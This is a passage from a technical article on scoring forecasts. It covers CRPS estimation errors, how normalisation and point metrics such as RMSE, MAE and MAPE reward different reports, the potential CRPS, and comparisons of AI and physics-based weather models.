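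Using the same grid changes the scores of similar forecasts by similar proportions, so these errors matter mainly for comparisons between leaderboards. Nicolaysen reports a mean CRPS of 1.07 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour for one pretrained model and 1.42 for a standard statistical model on 14 days of forecasts. The pretrained model's score is 24% lower, and an error of a few percent common to both models cannot explain that difference.

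A grid from 0.1 to 0.9 also leaves out the tails of the forecast. Suppose two entrants submit the same quantiles from 10% to 90%, but one would put the 99% quantile of demand at 570 MW and the other at 700 MW. They get the same score every evening, even when demand reaches 650 MW, which only the second had allowed for. A town that plans its reserves for the worst evening in a hundred therefore can't use the ranking to choose between them. Even the exact CRPS gives these tails little weight, because levels below 10% and above 90% contribute only 7% of its expected value for a correct normal forecast.

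The COVID-19 hub's metric, the weighted interval score, is the same calculation expressed in terms of prediction intervals. For a central prediction interval that should miss the outcome with probability α, the interval score is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The town's 80% interval runs from 462 to 538 MW, so if demand is 560 MW, its score is 76 + 10 × 22 = 296. The weighted interval score multiplies this by α/2, here 0.1, to get 29.6, which is the sum of the quantile losses at the two ends, 9.8 and 19.8. It then adds the weighted scores of all the intervals to half the absolute error of the median and divides by the number of intervals plus one half. The result is exactly 2/K times the summed quantile loss, where K is 23 for 11 intervals and a median.

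### How much the estimator affects a ranking

Many machine-learning studies compute the CRPS with GluonTS, a software library for time-series forecasting. Its standard setting draws 100 samples from each forecast, estimates nine quantiles from them and averages the doubled quantile losses. Adachi, Fujisawa and Osborne (2025), in *Fixing the Pitfalls of Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation by Kernel Quadrature*, tested this method on Gaussian processes, statistical models whose forecasts are normal distributions, so their CRPS can be calculated exactly. They fitted a Gaussian process to one to nine points on an artificial curve, sampled its forecasts at 200 points and compared the estimated CRPS with the exact values. Drawing more samples soon stopped improving the estimates, because the error from using only nine quantiles remained.

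They also tested the probability-weighted-moment estimator, which avoids a grid by rewriting the score as

CRPS = E|X − y| + E(X) − 2E(X·F(X))

F has to be estimated from the same samples, so each draw counts itself when the program computes the share of draws at or below it. The resulting error shrinks as the sample grows but depends on the forecast's mean, so switching a temperature forecast from Celsius to kelvin would change its score. By Adachi and colleagues' formula, 100 draws from the town's distribution would give an expected score of about 12.1 MW, while the exact value is 16.9 MW. Not every probability-weighted-moment form has this error. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses one that is algebraically the fair CRPS, with 25 samples per forecast.

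To see whether such errors affect rankings, Adachi and colleagues scored three Gaussian-process models on artificial data made of sine waves. The mean scores, in thousandths, were:

| Model | Exact CRPS | Nine quantiles | Probability-weighted moments | Their estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVGP | 8.140 | 9.033 | 8.214 | 8.111 |
| RFF-GP | 2.424 | 2.701 | 2.409 | 2.424 |
| VRS3GP | 2.419 | 2.702 | 2.397 | 2.422 |

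The nine-quantile scores are 11% to 12% too high, not far from the 9% calculated above for a correct normal forecast, and they reverse the order of RFF-GP and VRS3GP. The reversal is weak evidence of harm because the exact scores of those two models differ by 0.2%, less than the variation between repeated runs, as Adachi and colleagues acknowledge. An error that all entrants share largely cancels when they are compared, which weakens Adachi and colleagues' further argument that the estimation errors are about as large as the published differences between leading models. In the table, the error varies between models by less than one percentage point, which is too little to reverse a lead of 10% but might reverse a lead of half a percent. Entrants whose distributions differ more in shape could be affected more strongly.

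Their remedy has two parts. The essential part is to leave out each draw's comparison with itself. If the average then runs over all pairs of distinct draws, the result is the fair CRPS in different notation. The optional part, kernel quadrature, replaces a very large sample with a small weighted selection of draws, which saves memory and computing time but introduces a small approximation error. An organiser who collects samples can simply use the fair CRPS.

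### Dividing by the scale of the data

The CRPS is in the same unit as the outcome, so a leaderboard that combines many series usually normalizes it. The scaled quantile loss divides each series' average quantile loss by that series' seasonal naïve error, the denominator in seasonal MASE. The weighted quantile loss adds up the losses of all series and divides the total by the sum of the absolute outcomes.

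Suppose a retailer forecasts one product that sells about 10 units a day and another that sells about 10,000, with naïve errors of 1 and 1,000 units. Two systems have these average quantile losses, already doubled:

| System | Loss on the small series | Loss on the large series | Scaled quantile loss | Weighted quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 600 | (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55 | 600.5 / 10,010 = 0.060 |
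| D | 1.0 | 550 | (1.0 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.775 | 551 / 10,010 = 0.055 |

C wins on the scaled loss because it is twice as accurate on the small series. D wins on the weighted loss, in which the small series makes up less than 0.2% of the total. A retailer whose costs are proportional to the number of units misjudged should prefer D. The weighted loss makes sense only if the series share a unit of measurement, because adding megawatts to hospital admissions gives a meaningless total.

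Shchur and colleagues chose the scaled loss as fev-bench's primary metric for probabilistic forecasts, although they note that forecasting benchmarks more often use the weighted loss, which they publish as a supplement. They followed the M4 and M5 forecasting competitions, which used equivalent metrics. The scaled loss becomes unstable when a series hardly changes and its naïve error is close to zero, so they checked that none of their tasks had this problem. Their printed formula sums the nine doubled losses without dividing by nine. This does not affect the ranking, but it would make the values nine times as large as those of a leaderboard that averages the losses.

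A denominator taken from past data is also fixed before anyone forecasts, so dividing by it leaves a proper score proper. The weighted loss divides by the outcomes themselves. Errors therefore count for less when outcomes are high, and a forecaster can gain slightly by lowering the forecast. This incentive is negligible when the denominator covers thousands of outcomes, but it grows as that number falls. Context-is-Key, a benchmark in which forecasters receive text alongside the numbers, divides by the range of the outcomes in the forecast window, averaged over only five instances of each task. Nguyen and colleagues report that its official evaluation also caps each instance's score at 5, so that one very bad forecast cannot dominate the average.

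## What each point metric asks for

A forecaster who submits a whole distribution can report what they believe, but one who may submit only a single number must first choose which feature of the distribution to report, such as its mean, its median or a high quantile. The best choice depends on the metric, so a request for "a forecast" is incomplete unless it names a feature or a metric.

### Forecasting under a directive

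Murphy and Daan made this argument in 1985, in a chapter on forecast evaluation in the atmospheric sciences. They assumed that forecasters receive a "directive", such as an instruction to forecast the expected value. They called a metric consistent with the directive if following the directive gives the best expected score. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, developed the idea into a general theory and argues that an organiser must either disclose the metric in advance, or name a functional and use a metric consistent for it.

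Many organisers do neither. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed in 2009 that people who request forecasts of profits or economic growth often ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some forecasters may then report a mean, others a median, and those who fear one kind of error more than the other may report another quantile.

Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset shows how badly a ranking can go wrong as a result. On each of 100,000 days, the asset's value was the square of a normal variable with mean zero, whose variance changed from day to day. A "statistician" knew each day's variance, which is also the mean of that day's value, and reported it. An "optimist" always reported 5, and a "pessimist" always reported 0.05. The average scores were:

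| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the metric | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist ignored all the data and still beat the statistician on percentage error and, narrowly, on absolute error. The optimist won when the error was divided by the forecast. The last row is for the same statistician, who now knows the metric in advance and reports the best number for it. That number is the variance under squared error, 0.455 times the variance under absolute error, and 2.366 times the variance when the error is divided by the forecast. Under percentage error it is practically zero. These reports score at least as well as every rival's in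 every column, although the statistician knows nothing new about the asset.

### Consistent metrics

Write T(F) for the functional and S(x, y) for the penalty when the point forecast is x and the outcome is y. The metric S is consistent for T if, whenever Y follows F and t = T(F),

E S(t, Y) ≤ E S(x, Y) for every alternative report x.

A scoring function is strictly consistent for a functional T if T(F) is the only report that achieves the best expected score when the outcome is drawn from F. Consistency is the same requirement as propriety, applied to a single feature of the distribution.

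For squared error, let μ be the mean of F. Then

E (x − Y)² = (x − μ)² + Var(Y)

The forecaster cannot change the variance, so the best report is x = μ. Taking a square root does not change which report is best, so RMSE is also consistent for the mean.

For absolute error, consider raising the report from x by a tiny amount h. If the outcome is below x, the error grows by h. If it is above, the error shrinks by h. The expected change is therefore

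h·F(x) − h·(1 − F(x)) = h·(2F(x) − 1)

The expected absolute error falls as the report x rises, as long as F(x) is below one half, so the best report is the median. MASE only rescales the MAE, so the median is the best report there too.

Under quantile loss, the same small increase raises the loss by (1 − α)h if the outcome is below the report and lowers it by αh if the outcome is above. The expected change is h·(F(x) − α), which is zero when x is the α-quantile.

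Percentage error is absolute error weighted by 1/y, so small outcomes count for more. The best forecast is the median of the distribution you get by multiplying the probability of each outcome y by 1/y and rescaling. *Error measures* illustrates this with the roll of a die. The six weights, from 1 to 1/6, add up to 2.45. Outcome 1 has less than half of that total, but outcomes 1 and 2 together have more than half, so the best forecast is 2. Its expected MAPE is 52%, compared with 71% for the true average of 3.5.

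Several metrics can be consistent for the same functional. Absolute error is consistent for the median, and so is the absolute difference between the logarithms of forecast and outcome. If the outcomes are 1 and 100, an entrant who forecast 2 and 100 beats one who forecast 1 and 110 on absolute error, but loses on the logarithmic metric. Entrants know what to report once the organiser names the functional, but the organiser still has to name the metric that decides the ranking.

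Some functionals have no consistent metric. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that averages the outcomes in the worst tail, such as the worst 5%. An organiser who asked for that number alone could not choose a metric under which an honest report was always best.

### One belief and three best answers

Suppose the town's network operator asks how long a power cut will last, and the forecaster believes that the duration in hours is log-normal with parameters 0 and 1. This means that the logarithm of the duration is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Most cuts are short and a few are very long. The three best reports are:

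- under RMSE, the mean, e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 hours (99 minutes);
- under MAE, the median, e^0 = 1.00 hour;
- under MAPE, the median of the reweighted distribution, e^−1 ≈ 0.37 hours (22 minutes).

The last value follows because multiplying this log-normal density by 1/y and rescaling it gives another log-normal density, with parameters −1 and 1. The expected scores of the three reports are:

| Report | RMSE (hours) | MAE (hours) | MAPE |
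|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 hours | 2.16 | 1.26 | 197% |
| 1.00 hour | 2.26 | 1.13 | 113% |
| 0.37 hours | 2.51 | 1.32 | 68% |

Each report has the best score in one column. The mean is useful for budgeting repair crews over a year, because expected durations can be added together. The median is useful for a customer who wants a time that the cut has an even chance of exceeding. It is hard to think of anyone who needs the 22-minute forecast, since the forecaster believes there is an 84% chance that the cut will last longer. Yet in three business surveys that Gneiting collected, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage errors, the metric that favors this forecast.

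Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, also uses a log-normal example and describes the best report under MAPE as close to the mode, the most likely value. The two are exactly equal for a log-normal distribution, but not in general. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses a skewed gamma distribution with a mode of 1, for which the best report is 2 under squared error, 1.678 under MAE and 0.693 under MAPE.

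The disagreement comes from skewness. The town's demand is normally distributed, so its mean and median are both 500 MW, and the best report under MAPE is about 498 MW. A forecaster could therefore report one number for all three metrics and score almost optimally on each.

### Four entrants with the same information

In a real competition, entrants differ both in what they know and in which functional they report. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025), a paper on comparing AI-based with physics-based weather models, includes a simulation in which only the functional differed. The simulation drew 10,000 weather states, W, evenly between 0 and 10. Each state determined a gamma distribution for the outcome, and higher states gave larger and more variable outcomes. Four imaginary models were all given W. One reported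 W itself, and the others reported the mean, the median and the 90% quantile of the outcome's distribution given W.

| Model output | RMSE | MAE | 90% quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| W itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 |

These four outputs rise and fall together, so anyone who knew the formulas could convert one into any other. They therefore contain the same information about the weather and have the same potential CRPS, the measure that Gneiting and colleagues propose. Yet the 90% quantile ranks last on RMSE and MAE and first on quantile loss.

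If an organiser asked these four for "the most accurate forecast" and chose the metric later, the choice would decide the winner. The scores would correctly measure the distance between forecasts and outcomes, but not forecasting skill, because they would depend both on what an entrant knew and on whether the entrant happened to report the functional that suits the metric. The mean and the median differ by only about 2% on both RMSE and MAE, but that would be enough to reorder a leaderboard whose best systems are separated by 1%.

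Gneiting and colleagues also scored the same four outputs against the square of the outcome. The 90% quantile then scored best on all three metrics, because the squared outcomes were much larger than any of the forecasts and its values were the largest of the four.

### Scoring one number by several metrics

In *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, an invited commentary on the M4 forecasting competition, Kolassa (2020) treats a point forecast as a one-number summary of a predictive distribution and argues that the summary should usually change with the metric. M4 scored forecasts by two metrics, MASE and the symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average of forecast and outcome (Cerqueira, 2025, *ModelRadar*).

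An entrant whose single number is scored by several metrics can submit the best report for one and accept worse scores on the rest, or submit a compromise. The problem remains if the operator adds the metrics together, because the total is another metric with its own best report. If the operator added the MAE in hours to the MAPE as a fraction, the best forecast for the power cut would be about 0.53 hours, or 32 minutes, which is best under neither metric alone. Gneiting describes how the US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including RMSE and MAPE. He concluded that the Bureau's scientists faced "an impossible task" if they tried to minimize both.

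A competition's other rules can also imply a functional. Organisers often require coherent forecasts, so that the forecasts for individual shops add up to the forecast for the region. Means always add up this way, but medians usually do not. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* takes two independent series that both follow the gamma distribution above. Under MAPE, the best forecasts for the two series add up to 1.386, but the best forecast for their total is 2.674. If an organiser requires coherence and ranks by MAPE, entrants must therefore accept a worse expected score to follow the rules.

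The conflict is most serious for products that rarely sell. If a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with a mean of 0.6, the chance of selling nothing on a given day is 55%. The median is therefore zero, and a forecast of zero has an expected absolute error of 0.60, against 0.66 for a forecast of the true mean. A leaderboard that used MAE or MASE would rank the zero forecast first, and a shop that relied on that forecast would never restock. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, points out that sMAPE also favours a forecast of zero for products that sell rarely enough, and that on days without sales it gives the maximum penalty of 2 whatever the forecast.

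Researchers who have a full predictive distribution do not always match the point forecast to the metric. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), which forecasts the times between events, does match them, scoring the median of its samples by MAE and their mean by squared error. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) instead computes squared error from the predicted median. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) scores the median by both MAE and RMSE, though it notes that RMSE is aligned with the mean. If prices are skewed, using the median puts its probabilistic models at a disadvantage on RMSE against a model that reports the mean.

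Some evidence suggests that the choice of metric matters less in practice. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which error measures differed only slightly in how they ranked methods by average accuracy. Cerqueira writes that most metrics agree on the best model when the sample is large enough. Cerqueira's claim can't hold in general, because the reversals in the two simulations come from the definitions of the metrics and would persist with unlimited data. It is plausible when the distributions are nearly symmetric or when one method is much better informed than the others, but an organiser can't count on either condition before seeing the entries.

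### Asking for the whole distribution

An organiser could avoid the problem by asking for distributions. A distribution determines every functional, so the organiser can take its mean for RMSE, its median for MAE and its 90% quantile for the 90% quantile loss. Entrants no longer have to guess which functional to report, and one submission can be scored on several metrics without conflict. Gneiting proves that if a metric is consistent for a functional, applying it to that functional of the submitted distribution gives a proper score, so entrants have no incentive to misreport. The score is not strictly proper, though, because it ignores everything else about the distribution, so the organiser still needs a metric such as the CRPS to grade the rest.

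Gneiting and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the metric used to train a model and the one used to rank it also matters much less for distributions than for single numbers, because every strictly proper score encourages the same goal, sharpness subject to calibration.

The solution works only if entrants submit a whole distribution. Nine quantiles from 10% to 90% include the median but do not determine the mean. For the power cut, 39% of the mean comes from durations above the 90% quantile. The organiser would have to assume a shape for that tail, so the entrant's RMSE would depend partly on that assumption.

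This is most difficult for entrants whose systems produce only one number. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed time-series foundation models, which are large models trained in advance to forecast many kinds of data. It found that two thirds give only point forecasts or parametric forecasts, which specify the parameters of a standard distribution at each future step. The parametric models already supply a distribution, so the difficulty is with the point models. A point model's output is typically the mean if its developers trained it with squared error and the median if they trained it with absolute error, and an entrant cannot calculate one from the other alone.

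Such an entrant can build a distribution from past errors. Residual bootstrapping, for example, adds randomly chosen past errors to the new forecast. This takes extra data and work, and Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that it may miss extreme outcomes or a change in how the series behaves. The ranking then also depends on how well the entrant built the distribution, which may have little to do with the original model. An entrant who submits the single number as a degenerate forecast is penalized for the missing spread. In the power-cut example, the median alone has an expected CRPS of 1.13 hours, compared with 0.86 hours for the full distribution it came from.

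Gneiting suggests that competitions using several metrics let entrants submit a different point forecast for each functional. The same forecaster would then submit 1.65 hours for RMSE, 1.00 for MAE and 0.37 for MAPE. Entrants would not have to describe a whole distribution, but a team with a single point model would still have to retrain or adjust it for each metric.

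## Scoring point forecasts and distributions on one scale

An organiser who accepts both single numbers and distributions needs a way to compare them. The usual rule treats a single number as a distribution with all its probability on that number, so its CRPS equals its absolute error. Every entrant then has a score in the same unit, but the CRPS penalises point forecasts for leaving out spread. Alternatively, the organiser can convert all point forecasts into distributions by the same procedure and score those.

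### One number at every quantile

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual rule on a live leaderboard that scores forecasts of public data streams, such as river flow and air pollution, as the outcomes arrive. The leaderboard uses nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. If a model supplies only a point forecast x, the software uses x for all nine. When the outcome y is above x, the quantile loss at level α is α(y − x). The nine levels average 0.5, so twice the average loss is exactly y − x. When y is below x, the weights are 1 − α, which also average 0.5, so twice the average loss is x − y. The model's CRPS therefore equals its MAE in the leaderboard's normalized units.

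Wen and colleagues consider the scores directly comparable, because the CRPS applies to degenerate distributions as it does to any other, and converting a point forecast into one adds no uncertainty that the model did not express. But their paper also describes software that builds an approximate distribution for a point-only model, either by running the model repeatedly or by adding past errors to its forecast. The same model could score very differently depending on whether its forecast is treated as a single point or expanded into a distribution, so an organiser needs to declare which treatment applies.

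### The cost of leaving out the spread

If errors are normal, the expected CRPS of a calibrated distribution is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 times that of its central value alone. A system that submits only point forecasts therefore needs errors about 29% smaller to tie. The town's forecaster has a standard deviation of 30 MW, so a point-only system would need a standard deviation of 21.2 MW to match its score.

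The quantile grid changes this figure. Any grid that is symmetric around 50% gives a point forecast exactly its absolute error, but the common grids overstate or understate the score of a distribution. For the town:

| Levels | Calibrated distribution (MW) | Point forecast (MW) | How much smaller the point system's errors must be to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (exact CRPS) | 16.9 | 23.9 | 29% |
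| 9, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 18.5 | 23.9 | 23% |
| 21, from 0.01 to 0.99 | 16.2 | 23.9 | 32% |
| 23, from 0.01 to 0.99 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 37% |

How much an entrant loses by submitting only point forecasts also depends on the shape of the distribution. A calibrated distribution has an expected CRPS of ½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from it, and its median m has an expected absolute error of E|X − m|. Two draws are never further apart than the sum of their distances from m, so the distribution's expected score is at most equal to the median's. No fixed number is closer to X on average than m is, so the distribution's expected score is at least half the median's. Submitting the distribution instead of its median therefore lowers the expected score by between 0% and 50%. The reduction is 24% for the log-normal power cut, but only 5% for a product that sells one unit on 5% of days and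 nothing otherwise, because the median forecast of zero is already correct on 95% of days.

A normal forecast that overstates the spread has the same expected CRPS as a point forecast when its standard deviation is 2√2, or about 2.8, times the true one. Setting the two expected scores equal gives s² = 2√2·s, where s is the ratio of the forecast spread to the true spread. For the town, this is a standard deviation of 85 MW, which implies an 80% interval from 391 to 609 MW. Even rough estimates of the spread recover most of the loss from omitting it. Half the true spread recovers 80% of that loss, and twice the true spread recovers 61%.

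### Withheld uncertainty or the wrong format

These figures support the view that the penalty for submitting only a point forecast is fair. A single number gives a network operator no basis for setting reserves, and the score reflects that. Entrants can also avoid most of the penalty with little effort by estimating a rough spread from past errors. An organiser who supplied the missing distribution would be giving point-only entrants credit for work that their rivals had to do themselves.

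Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that a fair evaluation of weather extremes requires probabilistic forecasts. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible course of the weather, while an AI model trained on squared error estimates the mean of all possible courses. Comparing their scores therefore mixes differences in forecast type with differences in quality. Most weather services already issue probabilistic forecasts, and some AI models now produce them too.

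However, the CRPS penalty for omitting uncertainty can rank a less informed system first. Suppose a point system's errors have a standard deviation of 25 MW, and its expected CRPS is therefore 19.9 MW. It loses to the town's calibrated forecaster, who scores 16.9 MW with a standard deviation of 30 MW. With the right spread added, the point system's forecasts would score 14.1 MW. A town that intended to add its own estimate of uncertainty would therefore have chosen the wrong supplier. This case is realistic in meteorology, where weather services statistically correct raw model output before publishing it, as Gneiting and colleagues point out.

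Whether this penalty is fair depends on the leaderboard's purpose. If people will use the forecasts as submitted, a forecast without spread is less useful and should score worse. If the leaderboard is meant to find the best model to build a product on, the 29% is mostly a penalty for output format. An organiser can also publish two rankings, as Wen and colleagues do, with one for point accuracy and a separate CRPS ranking for models that produce quantiles or samples themselves.

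### How the potential CRPS works

Gneiting and colleagues designed the potential CRPS for the second purpose. It measures how good a system's point forecasts could be after the same statistical procedure has turned every system's output into distributions. The procedure is isotonic distributional regression, which Arnold and colleagues used to recalibrate the Frankfurt rainfall forecasts. Here it starts from single numbers and chooses the distributions that minimize the mean CRPS, while never giving a higher number a lower distribution.

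To apply it to one system, the organiser sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and takes one threshold at a time. Each outcome at or below the threshold gets a 1 and each outcome above it gets a 0. These marks are first estimates of F at that threshold, and they should never rise as the forecast rises. Wherever they do, the algorithm replaces the neighbouring marks with their average, repeating this until none do. The results for all thresholds give a complete distribution for each forecast. The organiser then averages the CRPS of these distributions over the same outcomes.

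Four evenings are enough to show the procedure:

| Forecast (MW) | Outcome (MW) | Distribution after the regression | CRPS (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 485 | all on 485 | 0 |
| 490 | 505 | half on 495, half on 505 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 495 | half on 495, half on 505 | 2.5 |
| 510 | 520 | all on 520 | 0 |

At a threshold of 500 MW, the marks are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The second and third are in the wrong order, so each becomes ½. At thresholds below 495 MW and at or above 505 MW, the marks are already in order. The potential CRPS is the mean of the last column, 1.25 MW, while the MAE of the original forecasts is 8.75 MW.

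The regression uses only the order of the forecasts. If the system had forecast 100 MW less every evening, or had reported the logarithm of demand, its potential CRPS would still be 1.25 MW. Any strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts leaves the score unchanged, which is why the four simulated weather models that reported different functionals all scored 3.52.

The score is zero exactly when the outcomes never fall as the forecasts rise. Its maximum is half the average distance between two outcomes, which is the uncertainty term in the split of the mean CRPS. For the four evenings, the maximum is 7.19 MW. Gneiting and colleagues define a skill version as 1 minus the ratio of the score to this maximum. It ranges from 0 for forecasts with no useful information to 1 for a perfect ordering.

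Because of this invariance, a constant bias does not affect the potential CRPS. A user who took the raw numbers from a system that was always 100 MW too low would run short of electricity every evening, but the system's score would be no worse. The score also misses some useful information. A system whose forecasts fell whenever demand rose would get the worst possible score, although a user could make them useful by reversing their direction.

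The score is also optimistic, because the regression is scored on the same outcomes used to fit it. In the example, two of the four distributions put all their probability on the value that occurred. The effect shrinks with more data. Gneiting and colleagues used about 730 forecasts per location and recommend between a few hundred and a few thousand. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), a study of rainfall in Africa, combines the regression with blocked cross-validation, fitting it on some blocks of data and scoring it on others. The study also uses the regression to convert ensembles to distributions, starting from the ensemble mean, which worked better than using all the members.

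Gneiting and colleagues call declaring a metric in advance "principally superior". They recommend the measure as an alternative for settings where a declared metric would put competitors on an unequal footing, such as when some systems were trained on that metric and others could not be.

### GraphCast against the physics-based model

Their main application uses WeatherBench 2, a public collection of global weather forecasts for 2020. They compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, HRES, with two AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. All three started from ECMWF's own estimate of the current atmosphere, which also served as the truth for scoring. The test covered air pressure at sea level, temperature near the ground, and wind speed, at horizons of one, three, five, seven and ten days.

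GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS in all 15 combinations of variable and horizon. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but lost to it on temperature. Temperature scores rose from about 0.20 kelvin one day ahead to just under 1 kelvin at ten days. When Gneiting and colleagues applied the measure to WeatherBench 1, the 2020 version of the benchmark, the physics-based models were clearly ahead, so the measure does not automatically favour AI models.

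GraphCast's lead was less secure under other conditions. When the AI models started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, their temperature ranking against HRES depended on which dataset was used as the truth. The differences were not statistically significant at very many locations. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* compared HRES with three AI models on a finer grid over land in 2022. One day ahead, HRES had a slightly lower potential CRPS than all three, including GraphCast, for both temperature and wind. At longer horizons, another AI model, Aurora, led on both variables.

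Gneiting and colleagues also tested whether the potential CRPS is realistic. They compared the potential CRPS of HRES, location by location, with the actual mean CRPS of ECMWF's operational ensemble, which is built around the same physics-based model. The two agreed closely, with correlations near 1, though the potential CRPS was somewhat lower than the ensemble's score at a lead time of one day and higher at seven and ten days. Two errors seem to offset each other: the regression benefits from hindsight, but a single forecast lacks the ensemble's information about the day's weather.

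A good product built on the physics-based model could do noticeably better than the model's potential CRPS suggests, even though that score agrees with the raw ensemble's CRPS. Wessel and colleagues found that a standard statistical correction lowered the raw ensemble's CRPS by 14% for three-day forecasts of land temperature in 2022.

### Lagged ensembles

Another way to get a distribution from a model that produces one forecast at a time is to combine its archived forecasts for the same moment. For example, forecasts of Friday evening's temperature issued on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday form a lagged ensemble, whose members differ because they started from different days' weather. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) scored AI and physics-based models this way in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather performed similarly as lagged ensembles,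 although GraphCast was better on single forecasts.

GraphCast, by contrast, had a better potential CRPS than Pangu-Weather everywhere. The two studies used different data, but the methods also measure different things. A lagged ensemble keeps the model's own spread, so a model whose successive forecasts agree too closely scores worse. Brenowitz and colleagues found that some AI models have this fault, and that training a model on errors several steps ahead worsens the calibration of its ensembles. The regression replaces the model's spread with one derived from the outcomes, so the score does not reflect the fault.

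Gneiting and colleagues object that a lagged ensemble contains forecasts with shorter horizons than the operational ensemble it stands in for, so its CRPS is decidedly too low as an estimate of the operational ensemble's CRPS. The potential CRPS uses only forecasts at the horizon in question. Brenowitz and colleagues describe their method as free of parameters, but Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, consider some of its settings arguably subjective. They concede that lagged ensembles, because they consist of complete weather maps, can show whether a model gets the relation between neighbouring places or successive hours right. The potential CRPS handles only one variable at one place and one horizon at a time.

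### A weighted version for extremes

The ordinary potential CRPS covers all outcomes, most of them unremarkable. Biegert and colleagues adapted it to extremes by integrating the squared gap only above a high threshold t:

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, for z from t upwards

For extreme lows, the integral covers the values below a low threshold. The average includes days without an extreme event, so it penalizes a forecast for a false alarm when it puts probability above t on an ordinary day. The same regression also minimizes this weighted score, so a fixed threshold does not require a new fit.

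They applied the measure to HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, FuXi, using WeatherBench 2 forecasts for 2020 and thresholds taken from the weather of 1979 to 2019. The ranking hardly changed as the threshold rose. For monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, type of record and horizon. For values above the historical 99th percentile, FuXi was best in 28.2% of all combinations of location, variable and horizon, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. These results used ERA5, the AI models' main training data, as the truth, but a check against ECMWF's operational data gave broadly similar results.

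Hindsight matters more here than in the unweighted score. Biegert and colleagues fitted the regression to HRES and Pangu-Weather forecasts for 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking largely held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the gap between the potential score and the one achieved without hindsight generally widened at more extreme thresholds. The procedure fails for records because the fitted distributions contain only values that have already occurred. They give a new record no probability, so every model gets the same score, which is the amount by which the outcome broke the record. The AI models' lead on records therefore shows that their forecasts contain useful information, but turning it into usable probabilities would require a different method.

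The weighted potential CRPS also does not measure how often a model forecasts an extreme. In the 2022 comparison in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, HRES forecast about 52% more heat records than occurred, and Aurora forecast 62% fewer. Neither HRES nor the AI models were consistently ahead on the weighted potential CRPS. A squared error calculated only on the records that occurred favoured HRES, because it leaves out false alarms. The potential CRPS removes over-forecasting and under-forecasting before scoring, but someone who issues warnings directly from the raw forecasts needs to know about both.

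Biegert and colleagues inferred from their results that AI models issuing distributions should be able to beat existing ensembles on extremes. Wessel and colleagues have since tested this for heat over land in 2022, with two AI models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen. Every system supplied an ensemble, so none needed converting. Three days ahead, WeatherNext2's mean CRPS was 25% lower than that of ECMWF's raw ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 17% lower. On the CRPS weighted towards heat extremes, including records, WeatherNext2 improved on the raw ensemble by 22–24% and WeatherGen by 16–20%, compared with 11–12% for the statistically corrected ECMWF ensemble. Depending on the horizon, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the raw ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

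## What the CRPS leaves out

A mean CRPS combines different kinds of forecast error into one number, and other proper scores weight them differently. An organiser who declares the CRPS as the primary metric therefore also decides how much outliers, volatile periods, extremes and dependence between days will count.

### Near misses, outliers and impossible outcomes

The main rival of the CRPS is the logarithmic score, which depends on the forecast's probability density f at the outcome:

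LogS(F, y) = −log f(y)

Like the CRPS, it is strictly proper, and lower is better here. With natural logarithms, the two scores compare as follows for the town's electricity demand:

| Forecast | Outcome (MW) | CRPS (MW) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% spread evenly over 515–525 MW, 10% over 525–535 | 530 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| 90% spread evenly over 415–425 MW, 10% over 525–535 | 530 | 88.0 | 4.6 |
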